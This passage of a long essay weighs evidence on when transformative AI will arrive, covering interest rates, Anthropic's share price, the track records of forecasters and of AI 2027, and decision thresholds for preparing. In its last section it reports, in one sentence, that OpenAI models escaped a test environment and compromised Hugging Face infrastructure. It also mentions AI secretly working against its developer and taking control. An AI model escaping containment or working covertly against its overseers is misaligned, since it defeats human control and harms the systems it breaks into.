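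The effect may also be smaller than it looks. The current study mainly uses windows of 30 trading days on each side of a release. Their combined length is more than twice that of the whole period, so they overlap, and a regression can only partly separate them. Thirty falls of 0.1 points would add up to 3 points, about ten times what Christensen and Rudebusch found in their three-day windows. Either investors learned most of the news early or reacted to it slowly, or much of the fall had other causes.

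If good news about AI lowers interest rates even slightly, low rates don't necessarily mean that investors expect little from it. But the study covers modest changes of opinion. If most investors became convinced that growth would soon reach 30%, the reasons to save less would probably outweigh the other influences on rates.

### Would investors push rates up?

An investor who expects transformative AI can bet on higher interest rates by selling long-term bonds, but the profit would be useless if AI killed everyone and hardly needed if it made everyone rich. Chow and colleagues reply that the bet pays off as soon as other investors start to worry, unless extinction comes overnight. They add that people can also borrow and spend now, which doesn't require anyone else to share their belief. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income. If they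 borrow $10 at zero interest, their expected repayment is only $5, and borrowing remains attractive until the rate reaches 100%.

This works less well in practice than in theory because few people can borrow large sums for decades without collateral, and anyone who turns out to be wrong still has to repay the debt.

A few convinced traders also can't move a market this large. Private investors held about $17 trillion of American government bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote. Chow and colleagues reply that large funds would not ignore so much money, since a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of those bonds by about $2 trillion. But a fund manager who doesn't expect transformative AI sees no mistake to exploit. Long-term rates therefore reflect the beliefs of people with a great deal of money, most of whom are not AI researchers. Chow and colleagues' argument also assumes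 only that prices include *public* information, and the most informative evidence about progress at Anthropic is not public.

Interest rates have many other causes, such as government debt, ageing populations and central bank policy. If investors were confident that growth of 30% was coming, its effect on rates would outweigh all of these. But a 20% chance of such growth might add only 0.7 percentage points, less than rates have risen since 2022.

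Investors may be slow to notice something that has never happened before. Chow and colleagues give two examples of investors reacting quickly. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any official finding. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the government announced its hydrogen bomb tests, although nobody had said publicly that the bombs used lithium. But in both cases the event had already happened and some people knew the answer. Investors were slower to react to the Covid-19 pandemic. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, then fell by a third in five weeks.

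#### When growth would not raise rates

The formula can also fail even if investors correctly foresee what AI will do. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection. If AI keeps creating new things worth buying, extra money may stay valuable no matter how rich people become. Someone with $10 million in 2040 might still badly want more if it could buy twenty extra years of health. In that case, expecting AI to go well would not raise interest rates, although the risk of extinction still would.

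Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more in case things go badly. A common version of the formula subtracts half of θ² times the variance of growth. Suppose θ is 1, and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 5% and the standard deviation of growth to 25 percentage points. The extra growth adds 3 points to the rate and the uncertainty subtracts 3.1, so the rate barely changes.

Investors might hold beliefs like these. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, inferred expectations from how much the largest technology companies are spending on AI. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high expected growth with large uncertainty.

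Some people may expect the economy to grow but fear losing their own jobs, and they would save more too. The paper argues that wealthy people, who do most of the investing, would still set the interest rate, and that 30% growth could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. The second claim is doubtful, since average income can rise sharply while many people's wages fall.

A different assumption about who gets the gains can push the rate much higher. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. In this model, households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%.

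### What Anthropic's share price implies

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. They closed the first day up 17%, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". Within a week they had fallen below $83. A Fortune article on OpenAI's slowing revenue growth reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, which implies a company value of about $2.2 trillion. The value therefore moved by some $700 billion in a little over two weeks, a far larger change than in any reasonable forecast of transformative AI over the same period.

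Anthropic could be worth $2.2 trillion without transforming the world economy. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, so the company must be worth about $5.7 trillion in ten years. If mature companies sell for 25 times their yearly profit, Anthropic would need to earn about $230 billion a year by then. Apple and Alphabet each already earn more than $100 billion a year. If profit were 30% of sales, Anthropic's yearly sales would be about $760 billion, roughly 0.6% of today's world output. That is about 17 times its annual sales rate in May 2026 and would require sales to grow 33% a year, much slower than they have grown recently.

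The same price also fits very different beliefs. The values below are made up, in today's money.

| What investors believe | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a large ordinary industry | 100% × $2.2 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Anthropic is probably overpriced, but has a small chance of dominating a transformed economy | 90% × $1 trillion + 10% × $13 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
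| A transformation is as likely as not, but shareholders get little of it | 50% × $3 trillion + 50% × $1.4 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

Shareholders could get little from a transformation if competition drives down an AI company's prices, or if a government takes over the company or taxes most of its profits. If AI causes human extinction, the shares are worth nothing. Chow and colleagues raise the possibilities of government action and extinction, and add that the best AI might come from a company whose shares the public can't buy. That problem has shrunk now that Anthropic is listed.

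They also point out that faster growth could lower share prices by raising interest rates. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $74 today if investors require a 3% annual return, but only $39 if they require 10%. Expected profits would have to almost double to keep the share price the same.

People may buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, wondered whether AI would replace his whole job within six years, and reasoned that technology shares would probably gain if it did. Someone in that position might pay more for the shares than the companies' expected profits justify, so a high price can reflect fear of losing income as well as hope of a boom.

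Shares also reacted less clearly than bonds to news about AI. Around model releases, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of NVIDIA, whose chips several leading AI developers use.

### How much weight prices deserve

Interest rates are evidence about whether growth will accelerate, but they are almost no use for predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive, because that could happen years before the economy changes.

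Market prices count for more as evidence about explosive growth. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that economic growth will reach 30% a year within fifteen years. They think that if it will, there is a 40% chance that investors would already have noticed and pushed the 30-year real interest rate above 5%, and that if it won't, there is a 5% chance that something else would have done so. Since the rate isn't that high, their estimate should fall from 20% to about 14%. If they think investors had only a 15% chance of noticing by now, it should fall only to 18%.

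Under the first set of guesses, a 30-year real rate above 5% would raise the estimate to 67%. This evidence would be most convincing if short-term rates stayed low and no war, debt crisis or surge in inflation could explain the high long-term rate. A further rise in Anthropic's shares should barely change the estimate, because investors who expect only a very profitable software company could push the price up just as easily.

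## How forecasters and company insiders have done

Share prices show only indirectly what investors expect. Forecasters and company heads have given dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check how often they were wrong and in which direction.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events), the public, AI experts, heads of AI companies and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company heads slightly overestimated it.

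| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
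| Work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. In early 2025 he didn't know whether AI would keep improving at the previous year's faster pace or return to the earlier, slower one, and his forecasts often ended up halfway between. He also thought of a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points. He should have thought of it as a doubling, because another doubling could later take a score from 10% to 20%.

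Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in April, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading companies may turn out to be too high. But early scoring can't account for an error as large as the one on FrontierMath.

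The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one 21 months later. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says Katja Grace had run the survey three times before, so the miss wasn't the result of an improvised poll.

If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, their median of 2054 still implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. The exact median also depends on the analysts' judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

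Other forecasters did little better. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Their median for 2027 was only 10%, and Todd's was 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

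Not all forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly low on an AI research test, much too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high on a test of fixing software (88%, against a result of 81%). Most of the forecasters followed AI closely, and half of the whole group expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

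Even this group badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for three leading companies was $16 billion, but actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. When people also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

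### Forecasts that were too fast

AI's pioneers often expected progress to come sooner than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which was even further off.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to much of modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than they do within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and that a shortage persists. This growth shows that Hinton's advice was bad. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could read scans better than people, because radiologists do more than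 read scans, and hospitals with better software may order more scans.

AI Forecast Ledger also counts two other predictions as misses. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Only one of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026 came true. But the site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, and people who want attention have a reason to name early dates, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often company heads are right.

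### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes vastly superhuman within a single year. Kokotajlo had written a similar account of 2022 to 2026 in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, said the 2021 account could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", although Alexander is Kokotajlo's coauthor on the new scenario.

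The scenario *AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, checked those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They turned each prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on the software-fixing test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose to 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

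In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They raised this to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. More data had come in, but Lifland and colleagues had also changed what they counted. They dropped the predictions about benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, left out one about a Chinese company for lack of data, and began grading AI's help to researchers separately for public and internal models.

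Dropping old predictions is sensible for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it is a bad way to judge the forecasters because it leaves out the software-fixing test, one of their clearest misses. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February they averaged by category, but counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, already within August's range. The rise from 65% is therefore only weak evidence that AI sped up.

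A milestone that the scenario puts 20 months away would arrive after 31 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, 29 months at 70% and 22 months at 90%.

The most awkward measure is uplift, or how much AI helps researchers. In August it was far behind the scenario and pulled the average down. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Research can hardly have changed that much in three months, so at least one of the estimates was probably badly wrong.

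The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and seek far more computing power by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Its record so far is good for a scenario that many people dismissed as wild, but its most important predictions are about 2027.

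### How Kokotajlo's date moved

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year for AI to arrive, not their median. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, a 15% chance of arriving earlier and a 65% chance of arriving later. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is later. As *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* explains, several newspapers compared the authors' most likely year with later medians, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

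Kokotajlo's actual median forecasts have changed a lot. They are for the arrival of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, or something close to it. The first two are inferred from the probability he gave to such AI arriving by 2040.

| Date of forecast | Median | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 40% chance by 2040 |
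| November 2020 | 2030 | Forecast of a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Wrote his account of 2022 to 2026 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Gave more weight to the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Largely agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's reasons for a later date |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Had just published the AI Futures Model |
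| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Saw faster progress in programming |

In August and November 2026 he moved his dates for other milestones earlier as well.

The change in August 2025 looks like good updating. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but the companies had done much larger training runs without any very large jump. He moved his forecast later because a sign he had described in advance was missing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* adds that people had hoped training on mathematics and programming would also make AI better at messier work, but in 2025 it mostly didn't.

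The new model from the end of 2025 is a better example of a weak method. According to the AI Futures Project, it forecast full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because it predicted a smaller AI speed-up of research before that point. METR's assessment then pointed to a large speed-up before full automation. If one debatable assumption can move the date by years, the model is weak evidence about the date. Kokotajlo seems to have understood this, since his median moved by only about a year.

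If a forecaster can predict that their next revision will be to an earlier date, they should already have made it. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier four times, then later three times, then earlier three times, so he changed direction only twice in ten revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer changes of direction would be 9%. This is weak evidence that he tends to move his dates too little at a time.

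The passage of time alone would have moved his median a little later, but it moved by more than two years between February 2025 and January 2026. His revisions are useful because he dated them and gave many of his reasons. Someone who said "maybe in ten years" in both 2018 and 2026 would look steadier, but no one could check their forecasts.

### One surprise doesn't settle it

The usual way to compare forecasters is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

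AI Forecast Ledger's only hit so far is from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did win gold, but Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16%, while Christiano had put it below 8%. If we treat those limits as their forecasts, Yudkowsky scores 0.71 and Christiano 0.85, where lower is better. Both did much worse than a coin flip. Someone who trusted them equally before the result should now put 67% on Yudkowsky being the better guide.

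The comparison is more reliable with more questions. Suppose an early forecaster gives ten separate breakthroughs a 30% chance each, and a late forecaster gives each a 10% chance.

| Breakthroughs that happen | Early forecaster's score | Late forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten AI breakthroughs a 30% chance and another gives each 10%. If the first breakthrough happens, the 30% forecaster leads with a Brier score of 0.49 to 0.81 (lower is better), but may still be behind after all ten. Even if 10% is exactly right, there is about a 7% chance that three or more of the ten will happen if they are independent. AI breakthroughs usually aren't independent, since one better model can produce several at once, so ten questions may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent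 ones.

A small difference in scores can also be due to chance. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

#### Benchmarks resolve and transformative AI doesn't

Forecasters get feedback on their benchmark predictions every few months. But no forecast of transformative AI has come true, and the deadlines for most haven't passed. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

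Good benchmark forecasts don't make up for this, because two people can agree completely on the benchmarks and disagree about what they imply for transformative AI. Suppose both expect a score of 90% by 2027, but one thinks a score that high would mean a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and the other thinks 10%. When the score arrives, they will have the same Brier score and still disagree as much as before. Epoch AI describes the difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil in much this way.

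Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted results on the AI research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but a gap that size would often arise by chance.

Forecasts of economic effects are more relevant to the question, and most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment by now. This is only weak evidence for those who expect transformative AI late, because forecasters who expect it early, such as Todd, had predicted the same thing.

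Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon provide a better test. Redwood Research interpreted it as about a 50% chance and gave its own estimate as 6%. Someone who trusted both equally should give about 65% of their trust to Redwood Research if July 2027 arrives without such AI, and 89% to Anthropic if the AI does arrive. A miss would count less against Anthropic than an arrival would against Redwood Research, because a 50% forecast should fail half the time.

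### Whom to trust

People inside AI companies see the evidence first, but they also have money and status at stake. Even employees without those motives probably joined partly because they expected AGI soon, so staff will give earlier dates in a poll than equally informed people elsewhere.

Forecasters can easily overcorrect for insiders' bias. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety lean towards early dates, and his median for transformative AI was 2060. By April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031. Insiders also don't always exaggerate. METR found that Anthropic's public report in August understated the company's acceleration.

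Some researchers at AI companies expect an Automated Coder by 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* sensibly gives such claims limited weight, because many other researchers expect later dates. The claims are still at least weak evidence, since if nobody at the companies thought they could build one by then, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

Outside experts have fewer reasons to exaggerate, but they have less information. Knowing how AI works also doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will improve. The researchers' median forecast for mathematics was nearly 28 years too late. Even the careful sceptic at Redwood Research expected progress to be slower than it was in some respects. In late 2025 he expected AI to speed up research engineers about twofold by early 2027, and he noted that METR's trend implied a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. The horizon had reached about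 a working week by September.

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. That works well for elections and wars, but it led them to underestimate AI when progress sped up. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill declines as questions become more unusual. It is also unclear how well human superforecasters' skill holds up on questions about things that have never happened.

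#### Stretching the insiders' dates

Todd suggests a simple correction for company heads: if they say something will happen in six months, expect it in six to 18. The table applies the same stretch, up to three times the stated wait, to predictions of other lengths. (Simon and Newell were academics, but their prediction is old enough to check.)

| Prediction | Stated deadline | Latest date after stretching | Outcome |
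|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | 1987 | 1997 |
| Musk, October 2016: Tesla drives itself across the US | End of 2017 | Spring 2020 | Hadn't happened |
| Musk, spring 2024: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Mid-2029 | Missed the stated deadline |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | Reached at Anthropic |
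| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Early 2031 | Open |

Amodei's prediction only just fits the rule. According to an Infobae report on Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But Amodei didn't limit his prediction to Anthropic, and other companies may have been slower.

Todd drew the rule from 18 months of forecasts, during which progress was unusually fast. It is reasonable for predictions about programming and test scores a few months ahead. Tripling the stated wait may not be enough for predictions that depend on customers, roads or hospitals, or that look years ahead, and some predictions will never come true.

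#### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster can combine different groups' estimates as follows:

1. Ask what chance each group gives to the same milestone by the same date.
2. Stretch company heads' dates before turning them into probabilities.
3. Treat people who rely on the same evidence as one source, even if there are twenty of them.
4. Convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, giving more weight to the group with the better record on that kind of question.

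Suppose the insiders' estimate is 80% after stretching, the outside experts' is 40% and the superforecasters' is 10%. The odds are 4, 2/3 and 1/9. Multiplied together they give 8/27, and the cube root of that is 2/3, or 40%. (A plain average of the probabilities would give 43%.)

Insiders have better information about milestones inside the companies, such as an Automated Coder, and giving their forecasts double weight raises the estimate to 51%. Their access helps much less on questions about GDP or employment, where base rates help more, and giving the superforecasters double weight instead gives 30%. The double weights are a judgement, and forecasters should change them as more questions of each kind resolve.

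## Acting when the forecast could be wrong either way

Someone can have a good estimate of when transformative AI will arrive and still not know what to do. If they give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, they could prepare needlessly or be unprepared when it arrives. Most of what they do to avoid one mistake makes the other more likely.

Preparing for something that never happens can do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. About one in 100,000 of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. People who prepare for transformative AI that doesn't arrive could waste money and years of their careers, and find that nobody believes their next warning. Hasty laws may also fit the wrong technology. According to an article in Lawfare, the definitions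 in state and federal bills may not cover future models, which will probably differ a lot from today's.

Being unprepared for transformative AI could do far more harm than preparing too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism, serious economic disruption and losing control of AI systems among the risks.

### The cost threshold

Preparation is worth paying for when

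probability of arrival × loss if unprepared × share of the loss prevented > cost

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which it pays:

threshold = cost / (loss × share prevented)

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million, and the loss without it would be $20 million if transformative AI arrived. If the safeguard would prevent a quarter of that loss, it would save $5 million, so it is worth buying when the probability of AI arriving is above 20%. If it would prevent the whole loss, that threshold falls to 5%. If it would prevent only a twentieth, it breaks even only if AI is certain to arrive.

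Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Someone who accepts this forecast should buy the safeguard that prevents a quarter of the loss, even if it only works until the end of 2027, but someone who puts the chance by 2027 at 10% should not.

The cost and the probability have to cover the same period. If the safeguard costs 1 every year, it is worthwhile only if the chance of arrival is above 20% in each year, which compounds to more than 89% over a decade. Comparing one year's cost with a decade's probability can make a safeguard look worthwhile when it isn't.

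Some preparation is useful even if transformative AI arrives late, so a lower probability of early arrival is enough to justify it. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems this autumn, and those fixes would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. If a safeguard costs 1 and brings 0.4 in such benefits, its net cost is 0.6, and the probability needed to justify it falls from 20% to 12%.

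The share prevented is usually the hardest number to estimate. Alexander thinks the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent safety team than with a mediocre, rushed one. But his excellent team has years to work, which it wouldn't have if AI arrived in 2027. The same spending may therefore prevent less of the loss when AI is close, which would raise the threshold.

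#### When the loss is enormous

The calculation breaks down if the loss is set high enough. With a loss of 20 million, the safeguard that prevents a quarter of it is worth adopting at a probability of one in five million. Someone who counts every future generation can make the loss so large that any probability above zero would justify the safeguard. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

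Numbers like these can justify opposite actions. Slowing AI down might prevent extinction, but it might also delay a medicine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If both losses are enormous, the decision depends on whether a chance is one in five million or one in six million, and nobody can estimate chances that precisely.

Acting on a 20% chance of transformative AI is not like Pascal's wager, since 20% is higher than the chance of rolling a six. The comparison applies better to the share of the risk that an action prevents, which can be tiny. If a donor thinks their gift lowers the risk by a billionth, no evidence could distinguish that effect from zero. A useful check is to divide the loss by ten and see whether the decision changes. In the original example it does, because the threshold would rise from 20% to 200%, which no probability can reach. Anyone using that example should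 therefore be able to defend the figure of 20.

### Should people plan for early arrival?

Many people who work on AI risk plan mainly for transformative AI arriving early, even if they think it's more likely to arrive later. If it arrives soon, few people will have prepared and the danger of AI taking control will probably be greater, so each person's work could matter more.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, set out a plan of this kind covering roughly three years. He assumed that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. At a minimum, the company would have to prevent theft of the model and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't secretly working against the company. Hobbhahn relied mostly on methods that were nearly ready, such as keeping the AI's written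 reasoning readable and monitoring it.

One commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn assumed governments would not react in time. His plan therefore left out work that would make them more likely to intervene, or to intervene well. That work now looks more promising because the White House has published an accord that calls for outside evaluators at AI companies.

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research organisation Forethought questioned the focus on early dates. It compared full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Assuming AI doesn't take control, its two estimators judged the future after a 2035 arrival to be worth 30 to 50% more than after a 2027 arrival, and 55 to 90% more than after a 2045 one. They thought a small group was more likely to seize power if AI came early, and that China and other authoritarian governments would have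 more influence if it came late.

The best date to plan for also depends on what a person can contribute. The table uses made-up chances and risk reductions, and counts a 2035 arrival as 40% more valuable.

| | Chance of this date | Risk they could remove | Value of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, 2027 | 30% | 2 points | 1 | 0.60 |
| Researcher, 2035 | 40% | 1 point | 1.4 | 0.56 |
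| Donor, 2027 | 30% | 1 point | 1 | 0.30 |
| Donor, 2035 | 40% | 2 points | 1.4 | 1.12 |

An experienced researcher can start work today, but a donor would struggle to spend billions well in a year. Money can also attract more money and people. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be about two to six times as large in eight years.

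These results are fragile. The estimators admitted that they might have ranked the early date highest on a different day, and a reader who worries less about China would value late arrival more. Still, Forethought makes a good case that "early dates matter most" isn't true for everyone.

#### Work that needs decades

If everyone plans for AGI to arrive early, nobody starts projects that take a long time. In 2023 the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that people should also prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years. His median date was about 2075, which now looks very late, but his argument for funding such projects doesn't depend on that date.

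Suppose ten donors have $10 million each and all correctly believe that a fast project matters twice as much as a slow one. If each donor backs the best project, the fast one gets $100 million and the slow one gets nothing. If quadrupling a project's money only doubles its results, the donors would achieve 12% more by moving $20 million to the slow project. They miss this gain, despite being right about AI, because none of them checked what the others were funding.

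Slow work could still be useful if transformative AI arrives early. Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that future AI could continue research that people had barely begun. That might work well for mathematics, provided people can trust the AI, but it would work less well for building an AI safety community in China, which takes years of personal contact.

*Enough about AI timelines* recommends choosing actions that make sense no matter when AI arrives, such as campaigning for a pause. One reader partly agreed, and added that people plan too much around a median year. If Alexander's dates are right, a plan that is ready only in 2034 has about a 50% chance of being too late.

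### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people treat uncertainty as a reason not to worry. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) pointed out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He thought people who argue about the future for long enough become pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to describe than a world where everything works out.

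Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the fallacy of saying that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that wouldn't make it safe.

Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected three candidates. The first is that inventions have never killed humanity, so AI probably won't. But more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, and that comparison supports the opposite conclusion. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, so its chance is 1%. But the possibilities aren't equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more of them. The third is that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. But proof may be missing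 because nobody has looked for it. Early in 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

He also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This has the same problem as counting possibilities. If AI could lead to extinction, dictatorship or lasting prosperity, a person who knows nothing can't give each outcome 50%, because the total would be 150%. People need some knowledge or an argument to arrive at a probability.

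Uncertainty doesn't justify assuming disaster either. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential Risk, AI* observed that real uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% or at 95% is claiming to know a lot.

Cowen's better argument is that the world will change whether or not people hold AI back, so no option is free of unknown risks. That is a reason to compare the options, but it doesn't make any of the risks smaller. He was also sure that international cooperation on AI was impossible, despite his radical agnosticism. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House took steps in 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

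### Choices that are easy to reverse

A person who can't tell which mistake they are about to make should start with steps they can take back.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Keep more money where you can withdraw it | Stop saving for retirement |
| Study | Add a course, or take a year's agreed leave | Drop out |
| Work | Try a new field part-time | Resign with no way back |

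Suppose a 30-year-old normally saves $10,000 a year but stops for three years, expecting AI to make everyone either rich or dead. If they are wrong, and savings earn 5% a year after inflation, they will have about $158,000 less at 65. Savings that are easy to withdraw also help if AI arrives early and the person loses their job to it before it makes anyone rich.

Governments can sort their choices the same way. A requirement that companies report incidents costs little and is easy to repeal. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told European regulators about the incident but that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and foreign laws increasingly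 share other basic duties, including risk assessments and published safety plans.

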